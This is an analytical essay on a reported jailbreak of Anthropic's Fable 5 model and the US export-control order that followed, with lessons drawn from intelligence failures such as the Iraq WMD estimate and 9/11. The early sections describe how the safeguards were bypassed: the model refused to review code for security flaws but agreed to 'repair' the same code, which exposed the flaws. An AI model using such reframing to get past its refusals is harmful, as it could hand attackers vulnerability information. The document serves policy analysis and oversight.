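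This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced. The models' training data may have included descriptions of the known flaws, and a test that even the weakest model passes can't show how much better the strongest one is. Anthropic also didn't state how many attempts each model needed or how many false alarms it raised.

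### Moussouris's reading of the report

Moussouris adds in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Amazon's researchers gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems but agreed to repair it. Opus was already on sale, so Amazon's report may have contained part of a baseline comparison before anyone called the White House.

Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, reported that Moussouris called the prompts ordinary defensive requests and said, "It's not a jailbreak." That denial goes too far, because Fable 5 gave in one form what it had refused in another. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The repair can therefore show an attacker where the flaw was. But Kahn adds that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities.

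Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic showed with a new classifier that a fix was possible, but the classifier also interfered with harmless coding work, as she had warned. After Fable 5 returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the security startup Corridor, organized an open letter against the order. It had just over 40 signatures on the evening of Sunday, June 14, about 100 on Monday and nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories included the chief executive of Sophos and staff at Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom.

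Cybersecurity experts wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They said GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi 2.7 could reproduce what the jailbreak reports described.

Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so their number adds little to the evidence about the technique itself. It is stronger evidence about what the other models can do, since many of the signatories use them at work.

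Stamos was more specific in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for every security flaw, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. He also said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. This claim fits poorly with the letter's phrase "not uniquely good", and it is more credible because Stamos opposed the order.

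### The officials' baseline

Officials compared the overall capabilities of models rather than specific outputs, as Anthropic did. The official who told Axios that other models fell short of the bar Mythos set was talking about everything Mythos could do. David Sacks reasoned the same way when he argued, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. On this view, the simplicity of Amazon's examples hardly matters, because the safeguards that failed were restricting the use of a uniquely capable model.

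There is decent evidence that Mythos was ahead. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. In ExploitBench's tests, the earlier Mythos Preview built exploits that took full control in at least 16 of 41 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in no more than two.

Other results show a much smaller gap. In the UK institute's simulated attack, one model succeeded in 3 of its ten runs and the other in 2, but ten runs each are far too few to show a real difference. On June 22, while both Anthropic models were offline, OpenAI released an update of GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 (Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026)). The government did not restrict the update. But CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and the main worry about Mythos was its skill with unknown ones. OpenAI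 also aimed the update at security companies and researchers, so a criminal might not have been able to get it.

The government also applied its standard to OpenAI's next model. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This is some evidence against the suspicion that they had singled out Anthropic.

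Anthropic and the officials could both be right, because Amazon's outputs may have been ordinary even though Mythos was not. It was unclear whether the technique could give users access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. A laboratory could have tested this with recent flaws that Mythos 5 finds and GPT-5.5 misses. Someone who didn't know where the flaws were would search for them using the technique on Fable 5, and a second person would spend the same time searching with GPT-5.5. If Fable 5 found many more, attackers would have gained something new. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the retests it described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

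### Who benefits from each claim

| Source | Claim | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new | Wanted its product back on sale |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 outperforms every other model at hacking | Sells access to Mythos 5, though the claim also supported the government's worry |
| Moussouris | The prompts were ordinary defensive work | Runs a security company and helped negotiate export-control exemptions for defensive work; Anthropic chose her as a reader |
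| Signatories of the letter | Mythos-class models are not uniquely good | Wanted the models for their own work; some are employed by companies that sell AI products |
| Administration officials | No other model reached Mythos's level | Had to defend an order they had already issued |
| OpenAI | Its models score close to Mythos or above it | Sells the rival models |
| Fort | Cheap models can do much of Mythos's analysis | Works for AISLE, whose flaw-finding system competes with Mythos |

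Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Neither point affects her description of the experiment. Amazon could have corrected that description but, as far as is publicly known, has not.

The interests matter most where outsiders can't check a claim. Anyone with Amazon's report could rerun its prompts on GPT-5.5 or Kimi in an afternoon, and the government had CAISI to do it. The claim that no other model matched Mythos is harder to check, because only selected organizations had access to Mythos.

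### The availability argument

Critics of the order relied on an argument with three steps:

1. Attackers can get the same capability elsewhere.
2. Restricting one source therefore removes little risk.
3. The restriction is therefore disproportionate.

The first step is true of only some capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that the best models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the closed ones. The strongest, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled.

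Attackers who only want to find simple flaws in code they already have can therefore switch to a cheaper downloadable model, which they can keep using even if a developer closes their accounts. No downloadable model is an equally good substitute for running a long attack by itself.

Developers can also make the first step look stronger than it is by choosing which tasks and rival models to compare. Amazon had picked the tasks in Anthropic's retests, so they were the right ones for judging Amazon's outputs. For a broader claim, the regulator or an outside laboratory should choose the tasks.

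The second step doesn't follow if the substitute costs more or works less often. Suppose an attacker has $1,000 (the numbers are invented). With the jailbroken model, each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 60% of the time, so the attacker can expect 60 successes. With the substitute, each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 50% of the time, so the attacker can expect 10. The restriction therefore prevents 50 of the 60 successes, even though the capability is available elsewhere. If the substitute also cost $10 per attempt, the restriction would prevent only 10. An analyst should therefore report how much attackers could still do with a substitute, as well as whether one exists.

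The UK institute's prices suggest that the substitute is often cheaper for simple tasks. In Amazon's case, the other models didn't need a bypass, so the second step looks sound for the outputs in the report.

The argument is weaker as a general rule, because every developer can use it. If three American companies sell equally capable models, each can truthfully say that restricting its model alone would achieve almost nothing, but restricting all three might achieve a lot. Each release also raises the baseline for the next one. If every new model makes attackers 20% more productive than the best model already on sale, and regulators always dismiss 20% as too small to matter, attackers will be about two and a half times as productive after five releases.

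A regulator can guard against this by also asking what attackers would still have if it restricted every model within its reach. For an American regulator, that would mostly be foreign models and weights that people have already downloaded. The gap between this second baseline and the jailbroken model is the most that any restriction could take away from attackers.

The fight over encryption in the 1990s shows how little an attacker may gain that was not already available. American rules treated encryption software as a munition and tightly restricted its export. Protesters printed working encryption code on T-shirts to show how easily anyone could carry it abroad, and the Clinton administration later loosened many of the controls. In Scientific American, the legal scholar Peter Swire compares that dispute with the June order. The comparison fits a simple request to repair code better than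 it fits Mythos, which runs on its developer's servers and can't be copied as easily as the encryption code.

A gap of a few months can still be valuable. The UK institute describes it as time for defenders to prepare before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. But defenders can use that time only if they have the strong models themselves. The institute also cautions that its results don't predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

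That matters for the third step, because a restriction can be disproportionate even if it removes some risk. It also takes the model away from people who look for flaws to fix them. Stamos warned that the United States was shutting down its best tools while China was stockpiling flaws.

If other models do the same work, defenders can switch as easily as attackers can, which somewhat weakens the signatories' argument that the order hurt defenders. The order did its clearest damage to the Glasswing partners who had been using Mythos 5 to repair their own software and had no good substitute. Amazon's technique gave attackers no access to Mythos 5.

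The availability argument is therefore strong against withdrawing Mythos 5 but weaker against pausing Fable 5 for a few days. A short pause would have disrupted defenders' work less, since, by the critics' account, defenders could have done the routine work with other models. It would also have given testers time to find the technique's limits.

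## Intelligence failures caused by overstated and understated warnings

An analyst can correctly judge a vulnerability's severity, generality and novelty and still mislead a regulator, because doubts tend to get lost as a judgment passes from analysts to decision-makers. Official inquiries have traced how this happened before the Iraq war. Others have examined warnings that were too weak or that nobody acted on.

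A warning can fail at five stages. An agency may collect too little evidence, or false evidence. Its analysts may misread the evidence. They may overstate or understate their conclusions when they write the warning. The warning may lose its caveats or be held up on its way to officials. Finally, an official who understands the warning may still make a bad decision. Better wording can correct an overstated or understated conclusion, but it can't supply missing evidence or make anyone act.

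### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, while Congress was debating war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such estimates typically take three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks, mostly by assembling text from earlier papers. They didn't send it to outside experts, who a senior official later told Senate investigators would only have been "an amen chorus".

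After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) showed that most of the agencies' major judgments went beyond the evidence. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments.

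The committee did not blame the rush for the basic errors, and most of the analysts said more time would not have changed their conclusions. But with more time, several of them would have caught sentences that claimed too much.

### From "we cannot confirm" to "Baghdad has"

The table compares what the agencies wrote in December 2000 with the secret estimate and the public paper of October 2002, all as the Senate Intelligence Committee reproduced them.

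| Subject | December 2000 | Secret estimate, October 2002 | Public paper, October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of biological weapons | "We cannot confirm" it, though one source reports it | "We judge" that it is active | It is active |
| New production of chemical weapons | No sign of large-scale production; small-scale production possible | "We assess" that it has begun | It has begun |
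| Chemical stockpile | 100 tons or less, extent uncertain | Probably 100 to 500 tons, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons |

In 2000, the agencies already asserted that Iraq had kept some old stocks, but they expressed doubts about other matters. By 2002 they had dropped many of those doubts, and the public paper omitted most of the rest.

Some of the uncertainty was lost within the secret estimate itself. Its opening summary, the "key judgments", stated without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", a sentence that appeared nowhere in the main text. The official in charge of the chemical section had meant it as a summary, and several analysts said afterwards that it should have begun with "we judge". A State Department analyst pointed out that many readers never get past the key judgments.

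The estimate ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, and the WMD Commission thought this gave the impression of plenty of evidence. An important caveat, that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear program than before the 1991 Gulf War, didn't appear until page 13. The claim that Iraq was rebuilding the program had already appeared twice.

Ratings of the evidence were also left out. In December 2001, analysts put the chance that Iraq's weapons program included smallpox at 40–60% and rated their information "poor". The 2002 key judgment, as the committee quotes it, put the chances at even but did not include a rating of the information.

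The public paper also obscured disagreement. Air Force intelligence, which had the most expertise on drones, thought Iraq was building small ones mainly for reconnaissance. The secret estimate included that dissent in a footnote, while the public paper said only that "most analysts" thought the drones were probably for biological weapons. The public paper added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland, but left out the secret estimate's judgment that Saddam Hussein would probably do so only if he feared for the regime's survival or wanted revenge.

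Officials said they leave disagreements between agencies out of public papers because an adversary could learn from them which cover story would be believed. That concern is fair, and an agency that knows a jailbreak technique has similar reasons to keep some details secret. But the concern can't justify cutting the words "we have little specific information", since Iraq would have learned nothing useful from them.

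### A conclusion built on a truck

The Senate Intelligence Committee used "layering" to mean building a new judgment on older ones without carrying their doubts forward. In its main example, which began in spring 2002, analysts took a type of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots as a possible sign of chemical weapons. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving such weapons, and from the movement that it had resumed production and held as much as 500 tons. An imagery assessment in July 2002 had cautioned that the truck might also be present during other work. A State Department analyst later said it could have been a water truck, kept there in case of fire.

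Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being right if the previous one was right. The chance that all three were right would then be about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Other evidence might have raised that figure, but a reader who saw only the last step could not tell how much that conclusion depended on a truck.

A jailbreak report can become more alarming in the same way. A tester gets one forbidden answer, someone infers that the classifier has failed, and someone else infers that users can access all of the model's capabilities. Each inference might be reasonable, but the regulator needs to know which ones anyone has tested.

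### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions as those Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 for its 81-millimeter rockets, and their walls were about three times as thick as those in the centrifuge design they most resembled. A chart in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate gave the wrong wall thickness for that design and left out the rocket tubes.

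The estimate attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies". Two members of that majority, the NSA and the imagery agency, collect particular kinds of intelligence and don't weigh all the evidence together. The four agencies that did weigh it all were evenly split. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency supported the theory, and the Energy and State departments disputed it. Readers of the public paper learned only that "some" specialists disagreed, not that the nuclear experts were among them.

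The vote also hid a disagreement about reasons. The Energy Department accepted on other evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, while the CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The WMD Commission thought a plain statement of each agency's view would have exposed the problem. Similarly, two agencies might call a jailbreak dangerous, one because it believes a hostile group has the technique and the other because it believes the technique works on every hacking task. If each doubts the other's reason, their agreement is much weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

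Deferring to experts isn't a safe rule, although it would have given the right answer about whether Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for centrifuges. The Army's specialists on conventional weapons wrongly judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, and their opinion made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges.

When Iraq said its aluminum tubes were for rockets, analysts who believed they were for uranium centrifuges called this a cover story and counted it as evidence for their view. But Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was lying, so the likelihood ratio was about 1 and the statement should not have changed anyone's assessment. A developer's assurance that a jailbreak is minor is usually weak evidence for the same reason.

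### Curveball

The judgment that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons rested almost entirely on an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not give the Americans direct access to him. He answered in English and Arabic, an interpreter translated his answers into another European language, and American officers translated them into English. The Defense Department's human intelligence service distributed about 100 of his reports without checking whether he was reliable, because it thought that checking was the analysts' job.

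The estimate cited "multiple" sources for the mobile factories. These were Curveball and three others, who each supplied one report. The Defense Department had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and it went into the estimate five months later.

Reports from several independent sources are much less likely to all be worthless than reports from one source. If each of four independent sources has a 50% chance of being worthless, the chance that all four are worthless is about 6%. If one such source files 100 reports, the chance that all 100 are worthless is still 50%.

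The estimate also called Curveball "credible". Analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think they trusted him. The analysts had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

There had been several warnings about Curveball, which the WMD Commission lists:

- In May 2000 the only American intelligence official to meet him before the war noticed that he had a bad hangover, and doubted his reliability.
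- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that a wall blocked the route he said the mobile units took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites.
- In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.
- That autumn a CIA division chief heard over lunch, from a representative of the service that was questioning him, that he might be making things up. Officials later disagreed about what became of this warning.

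Secretary of State Colin Powell heard none of these concerns before he presented the claim about mobile factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004.

### What better wording could have changed

The Iraq failure involved at least four of the five stages. Collection was poor because the agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons after 1998. Analysts then misread the evidence they had, the key judgments overstated it, and the doubts about Curveball never reached the people who needed to know about them.

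Even with accurate wording, the analysts would probably still have concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, because it had lied about them before. But they could have written something like "Iraq probably has some chemical and biological weapons. Our confidence is low, because most of what we know dates from before 1991."

That would have mattered when UN inspectors returned in November 2002. They found no sign of weapons work at a vaccine plant that the estimate had listed as suspicious. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the rocket explanation fitted everything they saw. If officials had regarded the estimate as a low-confidence judgment, these results should have changed their minds considerably, much as one failed test would cut the second-hand 60% in the earlier example to 15%. CIA analysts instead dismissed the inspectors as inexperienced or deceived.

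The analysts also didn't tell readers that they had leaned towards the worst case, and the WMD Commission criticized them for this. They had leaned that way because they knew American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. The CIA had been more open that June, in a paper on links between Iraq and al-Qaida. A note at the front described the paper's approach as "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections. An official who knows that an assessment describes the worst case can allow for that.

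It is harder to say how much of the fault lay with the decision to go to war. The Silberman–Robb panel had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to a line from its report quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Senate committee put off the question of officials' public statements to a later phase. Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift in the 2002 estimate suggested undue influence without proving it.

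### Britain's "45 minutes" and "beyond doubt"

The British government published its own dossier on September 24, 2002. It claimed that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but didn't specify which ones. Intelligence officials had understood the claim to mean short-range battlefield munitions. Some newspapers took it to mean missiles that could hit British bases in Cyprus.

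Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004. According to PBS (2004), he found the claim unclear and thought it should not have appeared in that form. He also called it "a serious weakness" that the dossier omitted the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of the evidence, according to RFE/RL (2004). The committee, which writes Britain's top-level assessments, had described the intelligence in March 2002 as "sporadic and patchy", but Prime Minister Tony Blair told the House of Commons that September that it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

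Butler nevertheless found no deliberate distortion. According to the summary published by the Acronym Institute, the government had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits" but not beyond them, and any blame was collective. Blair accepted the conclusions in full the same day (Hansard, 2004).

The Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by Sir John Chilcot, was harsher about the presentation. Blair wrote in the dossier's foreword that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, but the intelligence had not established this. The Independent quotes the inquiry's finding that the wording was deliberately chosen to rest on Blair's belief instead of the committee's judgments. Blair's description of Iraq as a "current and serious threat" to Britain also rested on his own belief, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds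 Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War*. The committee thought Iraq's aims were mostly regional and domestic.

The 45-minute claim was badly worded, and adding "battlefield weapons only" would have fixed it. The error in the foreword arose when the assessment was passed on, so analysts could not have prevented it by writing more carefully. Chilcot thought the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the foreword claimed more than the evidence supported. An agency that warns a regulator about a model could guard against this kind of error by asking to see any public statement that relies on its assessment and sending written corrections.

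### Israel in October 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Until the day before, Israeli military intelligence had maintained that war was improbable. An official inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, president of Israel's Supreme Court, reported in 1974 that the agency had received plenty of warning signs.

Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, the leaders of Israeli military intelligence explained away signs of an attack because of an assumption that Israelis came to call "the concept". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal, the agency concluded that they were holding an exercise. Its report of October 5 described the threatening deployment in detail but judged the probability that Egypt meant to fight to be low.

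A young intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, argued in two papers at the start of October that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but a superior did not pass them on. Early on October 6, a secret source finally persuaded the leadership that an attack was coming, and the government ordered a full mobilization only hours before it began.

Better wording would hardly have helped here, because "low probability" accurately expressed what the analysts believed. They needed someone to ask what they would expect to see if the concept were wrong, and how that would differ from what they were already seeing. A similar assumption about a jailbreak might be that the bypass must be minor because this developer's safeguards have always held.

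The Agranat Commission recommended removing the head of military intelligence and the army's chief of staff. It cleared Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defense Minister Moshe Dayan of direct responsibility, which angered many Israelis. Both had known about the troops on the border and could have questioned military intelligence harder, so their decisions were arguably partly at fault.

### The President's Daily Brief of August 6, 2001

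Five weeks before the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush received a brief with an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the article was the 36th item in 2001 on Osama bin Laden or al-Qaida, and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the United States.

The text was weaker than the headline. Much of it was history. It mentioned an uncorroborated 1998 report of a plan to hijack an aircraft, and suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks. It gave no probability, date or target, and recommended no action to the president. It also said the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations, which Bush told the commission he had found heartening. The commission found that the figure was inflated because it counted people, including one who was dead, instead of cases.

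The commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers again discussed the danger of an attack inside the United States before September 11. An analyst could have made another discussion more likely by writing, for example, "We think an attack here this year is about 30% likely, and no one is in charge of preventing it" (the figure is invented).

But wording was only a small part of the failure. No agency had learned the date or the targets. The CIA had known since early 2000 that one al-Qaida suspect held an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, yet it did not have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001. Both became hijackers. The domestic agencies had no plan for such a threat and no orders to make one. A perfectly written brief might have led someone to ask the right questions, but they would still have had to find the two men in time.

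### How false alarms weaken later warnings

The 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the September 11 attacks both followed alarms that had apparently come to nothing. Israel raised its readiness in spring 1973 after reports that Egypt would attack. The head of military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and his reputation improved when none came. In summer 2001, American embassies and forces went on alert after a wave of threat reports, most of them about attacks overseas. By late July the reports had tapered off without an attack.

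A regulator can reasonably lose some trust in an agency after a false alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a careful agency's urgent warnings are right, compared with one in ten of a careless agency's. If the regulator thinks an agency is equally likely to be careful or careless, it should give the next warning a 30% chance of being right. After four false alarms in a row, the chance that the agency is careful falls to about 9%, and the chance that its fifth warning is right falls to about 13%. That fifth warning may be as well founded as a careful agency's, but the regulator can't tell.

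*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with higher false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. This is what one would expect if people had stopped taking shelter because they distrusted the warnings, but it doesn't prove that distrust was the cause.

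An agency can protect its credibility by stating probabilities. If it gives four unrelated jailbreaks a 20% chance each of leading to an attack, there is a 41% chance that none of them will, so the absence of an attack is only weak evidence against its estimates. An agency that warned of "a serious threat" four times would look foolish, even if its analysts had believed the same thing. Stating probabilities helps only if the regulator remembers them, which is another reason to keep a record.

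### Betts's argument that failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that agencies can reduce intelligence failures only slightly. He thought that in the famous cases, the worst mistakes had most often come from the leaders who used the analysis, sometimes from analysts, and seldom from those who collected the information. Evidence about an enemy's plans is nearly always ambiguous, and leaders interpret it based on what they already believe.

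Betts also argued that correcting one kind of error makes another more likely. If analysts always assume the worst, they raise so many alarms that people stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to attack every consensus, colleagues soon treat the objections as a formality. If leaders hear from more agencies, they can pick the view they like. Betts concluded that governments should make modest improvements and choose policies that can still work when an estimate is wrong.

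Before the 2003 war, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programs to build weapons of mass destruction. The Senate Intelligence Committee traced the analysts' bias toward that conclusion partly to 1991, when they discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. The committee thought that criticism after September 11 for failing to "connect the dots" had probably made the bias worse.

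However, Betts's trade-off doesn't apply to every reform. An agency that lowers its threshold for warning, say from a 50% chance to 20%, will miss fewer real threats but raise more false alarms. An agency that withdraws a fabricator's report, or counts its sources correctly, can reduce both kinds of error. These reforms require few resources, and either would have helped the Iraq analysts.

The argument also applies better to some kinds of claim than to others. Betts was writing mainly about what an enemy intends to do, which nobody can test in advance. A laboratory can often test within hours whether a prompt gets attack code out of a model, and the result helps to prevent both false alarms and missed threats. Predicting whether a hostile group will use the code is much closer to the problem Betts described, and the pessimism seems justified there.

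Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares intelligence failures with attacks that intelligence helped to prevent. Dahl found that broad warnings rarely prompted action, but precise ones did when leaders were willing to listen. This suggests that agencies can do better by collecting more specific information, although they won't always be able to get it.

### Hindsight and the choice of famous cases

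People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were also told an outcome, and they judged that outcome more probable than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they hadn't known it. Anyone who reads the October 5 report today has the same problem, because they know what happened next.

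The Senate investigators knew that hindsight could bias them, so they tried to ignore the postwar discoveries until they had finished reviewing the prewar evidence. They also acknowledged that an analyst can be completely wrong despite careful work, or completely right despite careless work. Their strongest criticisms are of missing caveats and miscounted sources, because those would have been mistakes even if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons.

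Famous cases are also a biased sample because inquiries follow disasters rather than correct forecasts. Analysts may drop caveats just as often in reports that prove correct. If so, dropping caveats is a weaker cause of failure than the Iraq case suggests. The Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored are a better guide to ordinary intelligence work, and they were mostly right and underconfident.

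Even the Iraq inquiries recorded some successes. The Senate committee found the 2002 estimate's judgments about Iraq's ballistic missiles reasonable, and the WMD Commission examined Libya partly to learn why intelligence had worked better there. The cases therefore show how a warning can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens. Reacting to only one failure would lead an agency to overcorrect, by playing down its next warning after Iraq or exaggerating it after September 11.

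### Questions for a regulator

| Fault | Lesson | Question about a model vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Collection: no source inside Iraq after 1998 | Good wording can't replace evidence | Has anyone in government run the prompt? |
| Analysis and wording: Curveball became "multiple sources" | Count sources, not reports | How many teams got this result independently? |
| Analysis: the truck became 500 tons of chemical weapons | Carry doubts forward at each step | Which steps has someone tested, and which are inferences? |
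| Wording: "most agencies" outvoted the nuclear experts | Name the dissenters and give their reasons | Who disagrees, and what do they know about this model? |
| Transmission: the public paper lost its caveats | Keep the doubt in the shortest version | If an aide copies one sentence, will it still include the odds and the gaps? |
| Wording: "45 minutes" didn't specify the weapon | Define the event | Which model, task and kind of user does the claim cover? |
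| Transmission: Blair's belief appeared as an intelligence finding | Correct officials before they publish | Is this the analysts' judgment or the official's? |
| Analysis: "the concept" explained away the troops in 1973 | Decide in advance what would disprove the assumption | What result would change the analysts' minds? |
| Transmission and decision: in 2001 names stayed off the watchlist and nobody had a plan | Give the warning to someone who can act on it | Who will do what, and by when? |
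| Decision: earlier false alarms made officials doubt later warnings | State probabilities and keep a record | What odds did the agency give last time, and what happened? |

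## Passing secret evidence to a regulator and testing it

Showing evidence to a regulator may reveal how an intelligence agency got it. Suppose analysts find a jailbreak in messages they intercepted from a criminal group. If the exact prompt passes from the regulator to the developer and then to a newspaper, the group will realize someone is reading its messages and switch to another channel. American intelligence agencies have standing rules for this problem, although nobody wrote them with AI models in mind.

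### Describing a source without naming it

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as ICD 206, requires analysts to show what their judgments are based on. Numbered endnotes identify each report they used. A "source descriptor" covers the quality of one source, including its access, expertise, motivation and possible bias. In a "source summary statement", which the directive strongly encourages, analysts assess the sources together and explain which ones matter most and where they conflict.

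The summary statement would probably help a regulator most. For a finding like the one in June, it might read: "This judgment rests on one company's written report. We have read the prompts and outputs. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test." In a small industry, more detail can reveal the source, because very few companies fit a description such as "a cloud provider that has invested in the developer".

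Agencies remove the sourcing from public releases and may also cut it from less classified copies. In a crisis, they can send a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing up to 30 days later. Commerce imposed and lifted the June controls within 18 days, so a regulator might not learn what an assessment was based on until after it had reversed its decision.

The directive also suits documents better than experiments, because a developer can quickly change the model being tested. Agencies must keep a record of short-lived sources, such as phone calls, for at least a year. An analyst with a jailbreak report should keep a record of the model version, the prompt and every output, including those from failed attempts, for at least as long.

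### Tearlines

A tearline is a version of a secret report that leaves out sources and methods so that more people can read it. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209, 2012) requires a tearline to be consistent with the original report. Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request for one, and at most 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to critical infrastructure. The requester can propose wording, but the agency that wrote the report has to approve it. An agency that refuses must give its reasons, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head.

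Some threat reports go out before anyone has evaluated them. If such a report names an American target or a method of attack, its tearline must be unclassified and must label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined". If an agency's view of a source changes, it must also tell recipients promptly. The Defense Department failed to do this with the fabricator whose report ended up in the Iraq estimate.

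Finished assessments that draw on every type of intelligence don't automatically come with a tearline, so a regulator might have to request one. But the request procedure is written for intelligence agencies, and Commerce isn't one.

Sharing details of a jailbreak can also expose a source in a way that warning of a bomb plot usually doesn't. An agency can warn a stadium without revealing its informant, but an engineer needs the jailbreak technique itself. Perhaps only five people in the world have seen that exact prompt, so sharing it could identify the source. The directive tells agencies to write for the broadest possible readership, which would be a bad idea for a working jailbreak. Agencies could avoid much of this by writing separate versions for the regulator and the developer. The details in the table are invented.

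| Reader | Content | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cleared for the full report | The intercepted messages, the group's name and the prompt | Nothing |
| Regulator | "A criminal group very likely (about 90%) has a technique that gets attack code from this model. Our confidence is high because the evidence is direct. We have not tested how widely it works." | The prompt, and how the agency knows |
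| Developer | The model version, a new prompt that exploits the same weakness, and a wide range of dates to search in account records | The group's name, its own prompt, and how the agency knows |

The new prompt protects the source because analysts wrote it themselves. They would have to check that it still works, or the developer may fix the wrong thing.

### The duty to warn

ICD 191 requires an intelligence agency to warn a person or group if it has credible and specific information that someone is about to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). The victims don't have to be American, and the target can be a business or a building. The agency can deliver the warning anonymously, or skip it if it would unduly endanger sources or operations. In 1995 a CIA team in northern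 Iraq, posing as State Department staff, went to warn an American missionary that Iranian Revolutionary Guards had targeted him for assassination.

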